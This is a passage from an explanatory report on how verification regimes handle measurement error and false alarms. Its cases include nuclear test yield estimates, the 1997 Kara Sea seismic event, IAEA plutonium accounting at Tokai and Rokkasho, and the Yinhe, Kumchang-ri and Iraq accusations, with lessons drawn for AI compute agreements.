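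If the correction for geology is too small by 0.1 magnitude units and B is 0.75, every estimate is 36% too high, in addition to the random error. The table shows how often the estimate for a single compliant test would then exceed 150 kilotons.

| True yield | Factor of 2, no bias | Factor of 1.3, no bias | Factor of 2, 36% bias | Factor of 1.3, 36% bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 kilotons | 50% | 50% | 81% | 99% |
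| 120 kilotons | 26% | 5% | 59% | 73% |
| 100 kilotons | 13% | 0.1% | 39% | 23% |

A more precise method reduces false alarms for a country that tests somewhat below the 150-kiloton limit if the estimates are unbiased. With the bias, however, greater precision raises the false-alarm rate for a 120-kiloton test from 59% to 73%. The average estimate for such a test is about 163 kilotons, so with less random error, fewer estimates fall below the limit by chance.

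The same thing happens when the verifier collects more data. Suppose the Soviet Union carries out 25 tests of 120 kilotons each, and the verifier averages the logarithms of the estimates from the factor-of-2 method. The random errors largely cancel, so the standard deviation of the average is a fifth of that of a single estimate. The chance that the average exceeds 150 kilotons is less than 0.1% without the bias and 88% with it. Adding stations or more kinds of wave has the same effect if they share the bias. So a verifier with a wrong model of innocent activity becomes more certain of a false accusation as evidence accumulates. This could also happen at data centres, where nobody has yet measured the power draw of compliant sites.

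A correction that is too large causes missed violations instead. If it were 0.1 magnitude units too large, a test of 204 kilotons would, on average, look like one of 150 kilotons. Changing the correction therefore reduced one kind of error and increased the other, as changing an alarm threshold does, and people who worried more about Soviet cheating had a reason to prefer a smaller correction. But scientists can measure the correction's true value, whereas the right threshold depends on what each side is willing to risk.

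Random error in yield estimates gives a cheating state much less cover than a factor-of-2 uncertainty suggests. A Defense Department official told the Senate that, with this uncertainty, a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons could have been as large as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that a 300-kiloton test has less than a 1 in 40 chance of being estimated at 150 or below. The chance of this happening in three such tests in a row is about 1 in 64,000. A state planning a series of violations cannot know whether random error will raise or lower each estimate, and every extra test adds another chance of being caught.

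But repeated testing also makes false alarms against compliant states more likely. If a country carries out 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons, the factor-of-2 method has a 92% chance of producing at least one estimate of 225 kilotons or more. To keep the chance of any false alarm across the 20 tests at 2%, the verifier would have to set the alarm at about 450 kilotons. With a factor of 1.3, it could set the alarm at about 227. Both thresholds assume no bias. The study suggested that an estimate of 180 to 190 kilotons would be enough to conclude that a violation was likely, much as police do not ticket a driver who is barely over the speed limit. With a factor of 2, a single 150-kiloton test has a 25% chance of producing an estimate above 190, so an estimate at that level would be a reasonable basis for asking questions but too weak to support an accusation.

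Weapons designers cannot predict yields exactly, so the two governments had agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, although either side could ask for consultations about them.

### Measuring the bias directly

A bias can be removed by measuring the same explosion with a method that does not share it. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union did this in a joint experiment, with one explosion in Nevada and one in Kazakhstan. The American method, called CORRTEX, used an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens shows how strong the explosion is. The method does not rely on waves that have passed through the rock deep beneath the site, so the temperature of that rock does not affect the result.

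CORRTEX was claimed to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3. If the seismic estimate has about the same random error, one explosion determines the correction to within about 0.12 magnitude units. That is easily enough to distinguish a correction of 0.35 from zero, but not enough to settle a dispute over whether it is 0.25 or 0.35. Several explosions would narrow the range, and the treaty's protocol already called for data from two calibration explosions in each geologically distinct testing area.

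Calibration can also settle old disputes, because the corrected formula also applies to past tests. The Office of Technology Assessment reported an argument that if the Soviet Union had been cheating in Kazakhstan, it would never have offered to let the United States calibrate the test site there. The treaty finally entered into force in 1990, with a new protocol that let each side measure the other's larger tests on site.

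### The Kara Sea event

The 1997 accusation had a different cause. In 1996, the United Nations adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, and Russia signed it. On 16 August 1997, seismometers detected a small event near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has a test site. Two days later, a CIA alert told senior officials that Russia had probably carried out a nuclear test. According to the Federation of American Scientists (1997), the alert led the United States to accuse a country of cheating for the first time since the treaty was adopted.

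*U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (Smith, 1997), a Washington Post article, reports that analysts were already suspicious because satellite photographs showed workers lowering equipment into the ground at the site, with cables running to nearby buildings. One analyst thought the activity looked just like preparations for past tests. The event occurred close to 5 a.m. local time, and earlier Russian tests had also occurred close to the hour. Some of the seismic signals also resembled those from past explosions there.

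But about an hour after the event, computers at a prototype international data centre in Virginia had used signals from Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia to place it at sea, more than 60 miles from Novaya Zemlya. The committee of specialists that the CIA convened discarded the Russian and Swedish signals because it considered those instruments poorly calibrated. From the remaining data, it concluded that the event was probably at sea but could have been at the test site. Whoever wrote the alert then mistakenly stated without qualification that the event had happened at the site, and gave the coordinates of an earlier Russian test.

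American diplomats complained to the Russian government, and on 27 August officials released a statement about a seismic event "with explosive characteristics" near the test range. RFE/RL reported that Russia denied the accusation and demanded an apology.

The analysts had some reason to be suspicious, since earthquakes near Novaya Zemlya are rare and this one coincided with unusual activity at the site. But the activity also had an innocent explanation. Russia said it consisted of weapons experiments without nuclear fission, which the United States had also been carrying out in Nevada. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the activity raised the probability of a test that day to 50%, and that a test at the site had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing signals that pointed so far out to sea. If an earthquake there would almost certainly have produced such signals, the probability of a test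 falls to about 0.1%. The location was therefore the strongest evidence of innocence, and the committee weakened it with each of the two stations it discarded.

Other experts soon challenged the alert. On 21 August, Norwegian scientists told the Pentagon they were confident that the event was offshore. *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event* confirmed this using data from two Arctic stations. P waves travel faster than S waves, which shake the ground sideways, so the delay between their arrivals shows how far away an event was. The paper compared these delays with those from past nuclear tests and placed the event beneath the Kara Sea, more than 100 km from the test site. The Federation of American Scientists described a strong consensus among experts in four countries that it was a small earthquake.

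The government withdrew the accusation slowly. In early September, the committee reported in secret that the event had happened at sea and was unrelated to the activity at the site. In mid-October, a White House official still told Smith that the event was more likely than not an explosion. On 4 November, after an outside panel had reviewed the evidence, the CIA (1997) finally stated that the event was almost certainly not nuclear. Arms Control Today's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) noted that this had taken more than two months, even though the location strongly suggested an earthquake.

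The CIA still would not say whether the event was an earthquake or a conventional explosion. According to Smith, one reason was that the agency had few records of earlier earthquakes in the area for comparison. It had suggested a test after two days on partial data, but it wanted positive evidence before calling the event an earthquake. Such different standards make a false alarm easy to raise and hard to retract. The panel defended the speed of the first assessment, noting that policymakers expected to hear quickly about a possible test. That is fair, but a quick answer could have included the uncertainty about the location.

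### How analysts screen the automatic lists

The International Data Centre in Vienna has since replaced the prototype centre in Virginia. It processes data from a worldwide network of seismic, underwater and low-frequency sound stations. Its computers group signals from different stations that appear to come from the same event, and publish lists of possible events one, four and six hours after the data arrive. Analysts then review the last list, reject the false events, correct the others and search the recordings for events the computers missed.

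Analysts make a lot of changes to the computers' list of events. Over almost 11 years, the computers proposed 421,244 events and analysts rejected 224,643 of them, or 53%. In the dataset that *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026) used, analysts rejected more than 58%. Most rejected events are signals that the computers wrongly grouped together. The analysts also added 30,606 events in those 11 years, 13% of all the events they approved. A more recent comparison found that about 20% of the events in the analysts' list were missing from the automatic one.

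An error rate of 53% is tolerable because each automatic event leads only to an analyst spending some time on the recordings, not to an accusation. The computers can therefore use a low threshold. Even an event that the analysts approve is not an allegation, because nearly all approved events are earthquakes or other ordinary events, and governments decide whether one was a test.

Analysts still have a considerable workload. Ali and Alamneh count 1,019,870 events in the analysts' full list between 2000 and 2024, or about 112 a day. Of these, 815,005 met the stricter criteria for the official bulletin, which include how many stations detected the event. The share that failed these criteria rose from 4% in 2002 to 26% in 2022, as more stations contributed data. A more sensitive network detects more real events, but many are too faint to confirm with confidence.

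The older software, Global Association, considers only the stations that detected a signal, although a station's failure to detect one is also evidence. Suppose three stations record signals that could have come from one event, while five others record nothing. Each of the five would have detected such an event 90% of the time. If the event was real and the stations' failures are independent, the chance that all five would miss it is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. So the three signals probably came from different sources.

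In *NET-VISA*, Arora, Russell and Sudderth describe a program they built that uses this kind of evidence. It starts with the probability of events in each part of the world, and models how waves travel and how likely each station is to detect them. It also allows for signals that did not come from any event. The program then uses Bayes' theorem to look for the set of events that best explains all the data. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) reports that it missed 60% fewer events than Global Association in tests.

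The centre has used NET-VISA alongside the older software since January 2018 to suggest extra events for analysts to check. Ali, Qorbani and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA*, found that this increased the number of events in the analysts' list by about 4.6%. The gain is much smaller than 60% because analysts were already finding many of the missing events by hand. But the increase also means that analysts had been overlooking real events, as *NET-VISA from Cradle to Adulthood* confirms. Nobody knows how many events both the analysts and the programs still miss, so the 13% and 20% probably underestimate what the automatic lists leave out.

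A Bayesian program also depends on its model of the stations. Suppose the five silent stations are noisier than the program assumes and would detect the event only half the time. All five would then miss it about 3% of the time, and the program has overstated the evidence against the event by a factor of about 3,000. With ten such stations, the factor would be almost ten million. As with the yields in Kazakhstan, more data makes the mistake worse when the model is wrong, although here the result is a missed event.

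Checking the program against the analysts' decisions would reveal this error only if the analysts did not make it too. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores* proposes building the analysts' judgement into the automatic system, and uses the reviewed bulletin to decide which automatic events were real. This should remove many false events before anyone reviews them. But if analysts consistently reject one kind of real event, a program that learns from them will probably reject it too. An independent check would need events whose location and type people know without seismology, such as mining explosions that the operator reported in advance.

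## Nuclear material accounting

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. It chooses its false-alarm rate before anyone takes a measurement, whereas the negotiators of the test ban never settled how much uncertainty to accept. IAEA inspectors compare the plutonium or uranium a plant should hold with the amount that is there, and at plants that process powders or liquids the two almost never match exactly. This comparison works well at small plants. At the largest ones, ordinary measurement error could conceal enough plutonium for many bombs, and no choice of alarm limit solves this. A discrepancy too large to be measurement error can also have an innocent cause, as one of about 69 kg did at Tokai in Japan. The operator took eight years to resolve it.

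### Closing the balance

The operator of a plant keeps accounts of its nuclear material and periodically, usually once a year, measures everything on site. The gap between the accounts and the measurements is called material unaccounted for, or MUF. The IAEA gives the equation in its safeguards glossary:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. Suppose a plant starts the year with 40 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 295 kg. It should have 45 kg left. If the operator finds 42 kg, the MUF is 3 kg.

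When the material comes in countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the MUF should be zero, and any other result means something is wrong. At a plant that handles powders or liquids, every weighing and chemical analysis has a small error. These errors combine into a standard deviation for the whole balance, σ. If nothing is missing, the MUF follows a bell curve centred on zero with that standard deviation.

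Since the 1970s, the IAEA has published the σ it expects from each type of plant. The expected σ is 0.5% for a plant that makes plutonium fuel and 1% for a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel. The alarm limit is a multiple of σ, so an operator that measures badly gets a higher limit and could remove more material unnoticed. The IAEA therefore compares each plant's σ with the expected value.

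The operator could also falsify its measurements, so inspectors measure a random sample of containers themselves. If D of the N containers are false, the number they need to check is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where β is the chance of missing all the false ones that they will accept. Suppose a store has 400 cans of 2 kg each, and somebody has emptied four of them. For a 90% chance of picking at least one empty can, inspectors must check 176. If the thief instead took a tenth of the contents of 40 cans, checking 23 would be enough, but the inspectors would need an instrument that can tell when a can is 10% short.

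### From false-alarm rate to detection rate

The IAEA sets the false-alarm probability in advance to limit how many false anomalies its inspectors have to investigate. Its glossary gives 1% as an example of the small values it generally uses, and mentions limits of two or three σ. According to Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, an advisory group in the 1970s settled on a looser guideline of 5%, with a detection probability of 90–95%. Some researchers still plan with similar figures. *A Neutrino Detector Design for Safeguarding Small Modular Reactors* (2023) assumes a 5% false-alarm rate and a 10% chance of a miss.

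A reprocessing plant that handles 300 kg of plutonium a year with a 1% measurement error has a standard deviation (σ) of 3 kg in its material unaccounted for (MUF). A normally distributed error exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so a 1% false-alarm rate puts the alarm limit at 2.33 × 3 = 7.0 kg. The IAEA calls 8 kg of plutonium a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that somebody could make a bomb. If 8 kg is missing, the MUF averages 8 kg and exceeds the limit in 63% of cases. The false-alarm rates below count only apparent losses.

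| False-alarm rate (per yearly balance) | Alarm limit | Chance of detecting an 8 kg loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.9 kg | 85% |
| 2.3% (2σ) | 6.0 kg | 75% |
| 1% | 7.0 kg | 63% |
| 0.13% (3σ) | 9.0 kg | 37% |

None of these reaches 90%, the detection probability the IAEA aimed for in the 1990s according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995). To reach it at this plant, the IAEA would have to lower the limit to 4.2 kg and accept a false alarm in about one out of 12 years when no material is diverted.

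### The same percentage at a larger plant

A 1% error is 3 kg at this plant but 75 kg at a plant that handles 7,500 kg a year. The false-alarm rate in the next table is still 1%.

| Plutonium handled per year | σ | Alarm limit | Chance of detecting an 8 kg loss | Loss detected 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kg | 1 kg | 2.3 kg | almost 100% | 4 kg |
| 300 kg | 3 kg | 7.0 kg | 63% | 12 kg |
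| 1,000 kg | 10 kg | 23 kg | 6% | 40 kg |
| 7,500 kg | 75 kg | 174 kg | 1.3% | 298 kg |

The last row is about the size of Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant. Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a critic of the IAEA, cites a 1990 estimate that a loss there would have to exceed 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities, for the yearly balance to reveal it reliably. That estimate uses the older 5% false-alarm rate and a formula the IAEA once used for its accounting goals:

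detectable loss = 3.29 × relative error × throughput

The 3.29 is twice 1.645. The first 1.645σ keeps false alarms down to 5%, and the other 1.645σ raises the detection rate to 95%.

Lyman argues that the IAEA should accept more false alarms, much as people accepted stricter airport security after the attacks of September 2001. At the 300 kg plant, raising the false alarm rate from 1% to 5% would increase the detection rate from 63% to 85%. But at a plant the size of Rokkasho, which worries him more, the same change would increase it only from 1.3% to 6%. An alarm would then be almost as likely in a year when nothing was missing as in a year when 8 kg was. To detect 8 kg half the time there, the IAEA would have to accept a false alarm in 46% of the years when nothing was missing. It could instead try to measure more accurately, but detecting 8 kg 95% of the time with a 1% false alarm rate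 would require a measurement error of 0.027%, about a thirty-seventh of the expected error.

The Office of Technology Assessment objected that measurement error does not guarantee that a thief will escape detection because, as with test yields, nobody knows in advance which way the error will go. This is true, but if σ is 80 kg, a 1% false-alarm rate puts the alarm limit at 186 kg, and the chance of detecting a diversion of 80 kg is only about 9%. That might deter a state that needs to be almost certain of success, but probably not one that is willing to take some risk.

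A state that repeated the diversion every year would take a larger risk. After five years it would have removed 400 kg, while the σ of the sum of the five balances would be only about 179 kg if their errors were independent. A test on the total would have a 46% chance of detecting the loss.

### One yearly test or twelve monthly ones

A yearly balance can also come too late. The IAEA estimates that a state could convert pure plutonium compounds into metal bomb components in one to three weeks, while a yearly test may not reveal a theft for almost 12 months. Inspectors could close the balance every month, but each test would need a stricter limit, as with the repeated tests of power data. To keep the yearly false-alarm rate at 1%, the monthly rate would have to be about 0.08%.

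Suppose the errors at the 300 kg plant are independent from month to month. The monthly σ is then 3 / √12 = 0.87 kg, and the monthly limit is 2.7 kg. The table compares three schemes, each with a total false-alarm rate of at most 1% a year.

| Scheme | 8 kg taken in one month | 8 kg taken evenly over the year |
|---|---|---|
| One yearly test | 63%, at the end of the year | 63% |
| Twelve monthly tests | almost 100%, within a month | 10% |
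| Both, with 0.5% for each | almost 100%, within a month | at least 54% |

The monthly tests miss most slow thefts because each test covers only one month, and 0.67 kg a month is less than one σ. Using both kinds of test solves most of this problem. Other tests carry evidence forward from one balance to the next. Burr and Hamada (2014) apply one called a cusum test, which in its basic form adds each new balance to a running total, subtracts a small allowance, and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. Repeated small losses therefore add up. *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting* compares tests carried out at fixed intervals with tests that either raise an alarm or continue after each new measurement.

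The figures in the table are somewhat optimistic. A scale that reads slightly high in January will probably do so in December too, so some errors add up over the year instead of cancelling. Frequent balances also require the operator to estimate how much material is inside tanks and pipes while the plant is running.

An incident at the Thorp reprocessing plant in England showed how far material accounting can fall short in practice. In 2001, the plant's operator and European inspectors described its near-real-time accounting as fully operational. A few years later, a pipe leaked a solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium, and nobody noticed for eight months. Several safety indicators were malfunctioning, and the accounting staff were the first to suspect a problem, because less material was arriving than the records of incoming fuel implied. They were right that plutonium was missing,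 although nobody had stolen it.

### Seventy kilograms in the glove boxes

The discrepancy at Tokai's plutonium fuel plant, which opened in October 1988, also involved material in the wrong place. Technicians handled plutonium powder inside 17 glove boxes, sealed chambers with gloves built into the walls, and some of the powder stuck to the equipment. The designers had expected about 1.5 kg to stick in each box, or 25 kg in total. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy*, engineers and inspectors noticed the build-up soon after the plant opened, and an inspection in 1990 found about 20 kg. By 1994, about 69 kg had built up.

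The test correctly showed that the operator could not account for the plutonium, so this was not the kind of false alarm that a higher limit would prevent. The Nuclear Control Institute, a watchdog group in Washington, said in a letter that the discrepancy was 10% of what the plant handled in a year, which implies that the plant handled about 700 kg a year. With the expected error of 0.5%, σ would be 3.5 kg, and the alarm limit for a 1% false alarm rate would be about 8 kg. The discrepancy grew by roughly 12 kg a year between 1990 and 1994, so it would have exceeded the limit in a typical year. However, the test could not show whether the plutonium was inside the boxes or had left the building.

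Engineers from Japan and the Los Alamos laboratory in the United States built a system to measure the powder without opening the boxes. Its uncertainty was about 15%, or 10 kg for 69 kg of material. Even if the system measured the full 69 kg, the IAEA could not be 95% sure that nobody had taken 8 kg. The IAEA asked the operator to cut the boxes open, remove the powder and analyse it chemically. The operator refused, and the two sides argued in private until the Nuclear Control Institute made the dispute public in May 1994.

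The operator then agreed to shut the plant down, recover the powder and replace the equipment, which cost $100 million. In November 1996, two and a half years after the disclosure and eight years after the plant opened, the operator announced that it had reduced the discrepancy to less than 10 kg, which could still include a significant quantity.

The diplomatic damage is harder to measure. The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium* described the amount as enough for nine atomic bombs. Japanese officials insisted that none of it was missing, and *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994), in the anti-nuclear group publication Nuclear Monitor, reported their explanation that the plutonium had collected as dust. Even a prominent Japanese critic of nuclear power doubted that it had left the plant. But Japan was pressing North Korea to account for its own plutonium at the time, and North Korea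 made use of the embarrassment. In a statement that the IAEA circulated as *Communication Dated 3 June 1994* (1994), North Korea accused inspectors of making an issue of a tiny amount of its plutonium while defending a much larger amount in Japan. It also claimed that the IAEA had known nothing about the build-up, which contradicts the accounts of years of consultation.

Another discrepancy, at a separate reprocessing plant in Tokai, lasted even longer. In January 2003 the Japanese government reported that the plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than estimated from the incoming fuel. Dawn gave the amount extracted as 6,890 kg, so about 3% was unaccounted for. The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003) reported that the government denied anyone had removed plutonium. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*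 (2003) reported that the IAEA acknowledged nobody had adequately measured the plutonium in the waste, but remained confident that there had been no diversion. Japan later attributed 118 kg to waste and 29 kg to radioactive decay. The remaining 59 kg was less than 1% of the total, which is within the expected error but equal to seven significant quantities. Lyman doubted that the operator could know the amount in the waste so precisely.

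### What an AI agreement could copy

The IAEA made no accusation over the Tokai discrepancies, partly because it follows up discrepancies as a normal part of its work. Its routine inspections cover the possible causes of MUF, so inspectors can ask for an explanation without alleging a violation. If the state's information is inadequate, the IAEA can consult the state about a special inspection, with access to more places or records. An AI agreement could copy this sequence fairly easily if it treats some unexplained difference as normal from the start. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, and recommends that states start with a limited AI system that they can extend.

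Confidentiality gave the engineers time to investigate before other governments drew conclusions, but it also let the operator refuse to open the boxes for years without political consequences. Under an AI agreement, a discrepancy could stay confidential for a fixed period and then be reported to all the parties if the operator has not resolved it.

Japan also benefited from trust, which an agreement's procedures cannot create. Few people thought it was secretly building a bomb, so stuck powder was still a more likely explanation for a large discrepancy than theft. North Korea's complaint about double standards was weak, because inspectors had found its declarations false and it had refused the inspections that might have explained why. But the IAEA is under pressure to treat all states equally, and a false-alarm rate fixed in advance at least gives every state the same test.

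The balance itself might work for computation. A verifier could take the total capacity of a site's chips over a year and subtract the declared work and the idle time. The 5,000-chip run from the earlier example would use about 790 chip-years (one chip working for one year). Assuming the balance had a 1% error, a verifier that accepted a 1% false-alarm rate would have a 95% chance of detecting this run at a site with 20,000 chips, but only a 6% chance at a site with 100,000. Closing the balance every two months would raise the chance at the larger site to about 97% if the whole run fell within one period, or to about 50% if the run was split evenly between two.

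Remeasurement is the hardest part of nuclear accounting to copy in AI agreements. Apart from slow radioactive decay, plutonium does not disappear when the accounts are wrong, so the operator could open the glove boxes in 1994 and recover powder that had been there since 1988. Japan was still correcting its accounts a decade later. CNIC's *Data*, the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center's summary of Japan's plutonium holdings in 2004, shows an apparent gain of 11.8 kg that year, mostly from material stuck in glove boxes that the operator could finally measure.

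A chip that spent last month training a model looks the same today as one that was idle, so if the balance shows that 790 chip-years are missing, the verifier can investigate only with records such as power readings, logs and stored requests. When these survive, they may settle the question better than any instrument at Tokai could, because recomputing a stored request can give an exact match. But the operator has to keep them, along with everything needed to rerun the old model, for as long as a dispute might last. For the 200,000-chip fleet in the proposed audit, with 17 billion requests a day, the text of the replies alone would take up about 40 terabytes a day, assuming an average of 600 tokens per reply and four bytes per token. The glove-box discrepancy took eight years to resolve, and storing the replies for that long would take around 120,000 terabytes. The operator could store much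 less if the verifier chose its samples every day and let the operator delete the rest, but nobody could then go back for more evidence if a discrepancy appeared later.

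## Accusations that inspections did not confirm

Some suspicions have led to inspections that found nothing. In 1993, the United States said that a Chinese ship was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons. In 1998, it suspected that North Korea was building an underground nuclear plant, and before the 2003 invasion it was sure that Iraq possessed banned weapons. The consequences ranged from a diplomatic embarrassment to a war. They depended less on how wrong the United States was than on how much doubt it admitted and whether it waited for and believed the inspectors' results.

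### The Yinhe

In the summer of 1993, American intelligence agencies received reports that the container ship Yinhe was carrying two ingredients of poison gas from China to Iran. John Tkacik, then the chief China analyst at the State Department's intelligence bureau, recalled that his colleagues considered this intelligence "solid gold" (interview excerpted in van Heijst 2018, *Spy vs. Spy*). The CIA worried that China would get rid of the evidence if it knew about the suspicion, so American diplomats at first asked only whether exporting such a chemical would break Chinese law. They wanted the ship to leave Chinese ports before they made the accusation.

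Customs officers in Singapore found the suspect container on the ship's cargo list, bound for Iran. But the containers were packed too tightly for anyone to open the doors. The list showed that the container existed, but not whether its contents were harmless.

China denied the accusation and made the dispute public in early August. American ships and aircraft tracked the Yinhe until China agreed to a search led by Saudi officials at the port of Dammam. The inspectors checked the suspect container first and found toys and ballpoint pens. They found no chemicals in the other containers either.

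The State Department's spokesman admitted this in a written statement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*. He called the inconvenience "unfortunate" but did not apologise, and still described the original sources as credible. Privately, some officials insisted the chemicals had been on board when the ship left China and that somebody had since unloaded or dumped them.

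A search could not easily refute that belief. Suppose an official was 90% sure that the ship had left with the chemicals, and thought the crew had a 10% chance of getting rid of them unseen. Finding nothing should have reduced the official's confidence to 47%. If the official thought the crew had a 50% chance, confidence should have fallen only to 82%. Officials who thought the cargo was easy to dump were therefore demanding an inspection that could confirm their belief but would weaken it only slightly if it found nothing.

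A simpler explanation is that the American reports came from credible sources but described a planned shipment that never took place. Hua, a former engineer in China's missile programme, told the Stanford University News Service that the chemicals were on the original loading list, but that Chinese customs had blocked their export. Tkacik also thought it possible that the container had missed the ship, or that China had planted the story to embarrass the United States. He said his colleagues never found out which.

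China demanded a public apology and $13 million in damages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*. The Foreign Ministry said the incident had caused heavy political and economic losses, and called the United States a "self-styled world cop". Chinese officials also used the mistake to cast doubt on a separate American claim that China had sold M-11 missile parts to Pakistan. That claim had just led to trade sanctions, and it was probably true, since American intelligence agencies said publicly in 1999 that Pakistan had M-11 missiles from China. Tkacik said in 2001 that Chinese officials had cited the Yinhe ever since as a reason to ignore American warnings.

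Robert Gates, a former CIA director, feared that the embarrassment would make everyone too cautious. But one senior official said it did not matter whether the chemicals had been on the ship, as long as other countries noticed that the United States would act. That view makes a false alarm seem almost harmless because it ignores the harm to China and Saudi Arabia and the damage to later warnings.

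### Kumchang-ri

Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea froze plutonium production at its Yongbyon complex in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. International inspectors there confirmed the freeze, but American officials suspected that North Korea was building a replacement under a mountain at Kumchang-ri, about 40 km away.

According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, satellite photographs had shown tunnels and pipelines there since 1989, and the military crew that built Yongbyon was working on the site. The dams and pipelines could have cooled a reactor. The Federation of American Scientists' *Kumchangni* put the excavation at 400,000 cubic metres, enough for a 200-megawatt reactor. All of this was consistent with a nuclear plant, but much of it was also consistent with another large underground military project.

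Officials described the same evidence with different degrees of confidence. On 19 November 1998, the American envoy Charles Kartman said there was "compelling evidence" that the site was meant for nuclear activities, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 23 November, 1998* (1998). Two days later, in the White House's *Press Briefing by National Security Advisor Sandy Berger* (1998), Berger said there was no conclusive evidence of the site's purpose. Meanwhile, a South Korean opposition politician claimed that North Korea would soon make enough plutonium for eight to ten bombs a year.

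North Korea demanded $300 million for access, which The Independent's *Koreans refuse access to ‘reactor’* described as compensation to be paid if the suspicions turned out to be unfounded. Such a payment would make the accuser bear part of the cost of a false alarm. An accuser who was 90% sure would pay $30 million on average, and one who was 50% sure would pay $150 million. But the payment would also reward a state for digging suspicious-looking underground sites. The United States refused the demand, and Perry's *Review of United States Policy Toward North Korea* (1999) rejected the wider idea of paying North Korea for security because it would encourage blackmail.

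The two sides reached a deal in March 1999, after a fourth round of talks. In return for access, the United States offered a project to improve potato farming, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection*. It also gave North Korea food, and the two governments' critics and supporters disagreed about whether the food was part of the payment for access. NTI values the 600,000 tons North Korea received at about $300 million, the sum North Korea had originally demanded. But the United States said its food aid was purely humanitarian, and it had already given 500,000 tons the year before. If only the extra 100,000 tons count as payment, access cost about $50 million at NTI's valuation.

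Fourteen Americans visited the Kumchang-ni site in May 1999 and spent two days walking through the tunnels. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) describes their findings. The tunnels were almost all bare rock, with no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The team concluded that the site did not violate the agreement. Its size and layout were unsuitable for a plutonium reactor, although North Korea could have adapted it with substantial work. A second team found the site unchanged a year later, according to the State Department's *Second Kumchang-Ni Site Visit Completed* (2000).

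Sceptics pointed out that satellite images had shown more vehicles and people at the site before the first visit, so North Korea might have removed equipment. American officials raised the same objection about the Yinhe, whose crew could have thrown cargo overboard in a night. The objection is much weaker here, because nobody could turn a finished reactor hall back into a bare tunnel of a different shape in a few weeks.

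The visit also helped preserve the Agreed Framework. Congress had threatened to stop paying for the fuel oil, and released $35 million on condition that the president certify that North Korea was not carrying out nuclear activities outside the agreement. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang* described the inspection as likely to help meet such conditions. Perry's review recommended keeping the agreement and noted that the agreement had provided the basis for the talks on access. By that autumn, North Korea had suspended long-range missile tests and the United States was easing sanctions.

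North Korea's news agency claimed that the empty tunnels had embarrassed the United States, as Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999) reported. But the embarrassment was fairly small, because the White House had publicly admitted that it might be wrong and had asked for an inspection before drawing a conclusion.

### Iraq before 2003

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Much of the evidence was ambiguous. Iraq had tried to buy thousands of strong aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for enriching uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy correctly thought the tubes were more suitable for artillery rockets. Satellite photographs of ammunition depots showed tanker trucks that analysts associated with chemical weapons,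 though such trucks also had ordinary uses. A defector known as Curveball had made up his account of mobile laboratories for biological weapons.

A commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgements about these weapons. Analysts had concluded from the trucks that activity at suspected chemical sites had increased, but the commission found that satellites had also been photographing those sites more often. If an innocent depot has a 5% chance of showing a suspicious truck in any one photograph, the chance of seeing at least one is 40% with 10 photographs and 64% with 20. The extra photographs produced more alarms, just as extra five-minute windows do for a power meter.

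Earlier mistakes had also made analysts more willing to raise an alarm. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was far more advanced than foreign governments had believed. Lord Butler's 2004 inquiry found that British intelligence tended to overreact to such errors. The US Senate's intelligence committee found that American analysts had explained away evidence that contradicted their assumptions. When they found no sign of a weapons programme, they often attributed this to Iraqi concealment. They should have become at least somewhat less suspicious when they found no weapons, since finding them would have increased their suspicion.

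United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out hundreds of inspections. On 7 March 2003, the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that the agency had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The chemical and biological inspectors had found no stockpiles but still had unanswered questions. They wanted several more months, but the invasion began within two weeks.

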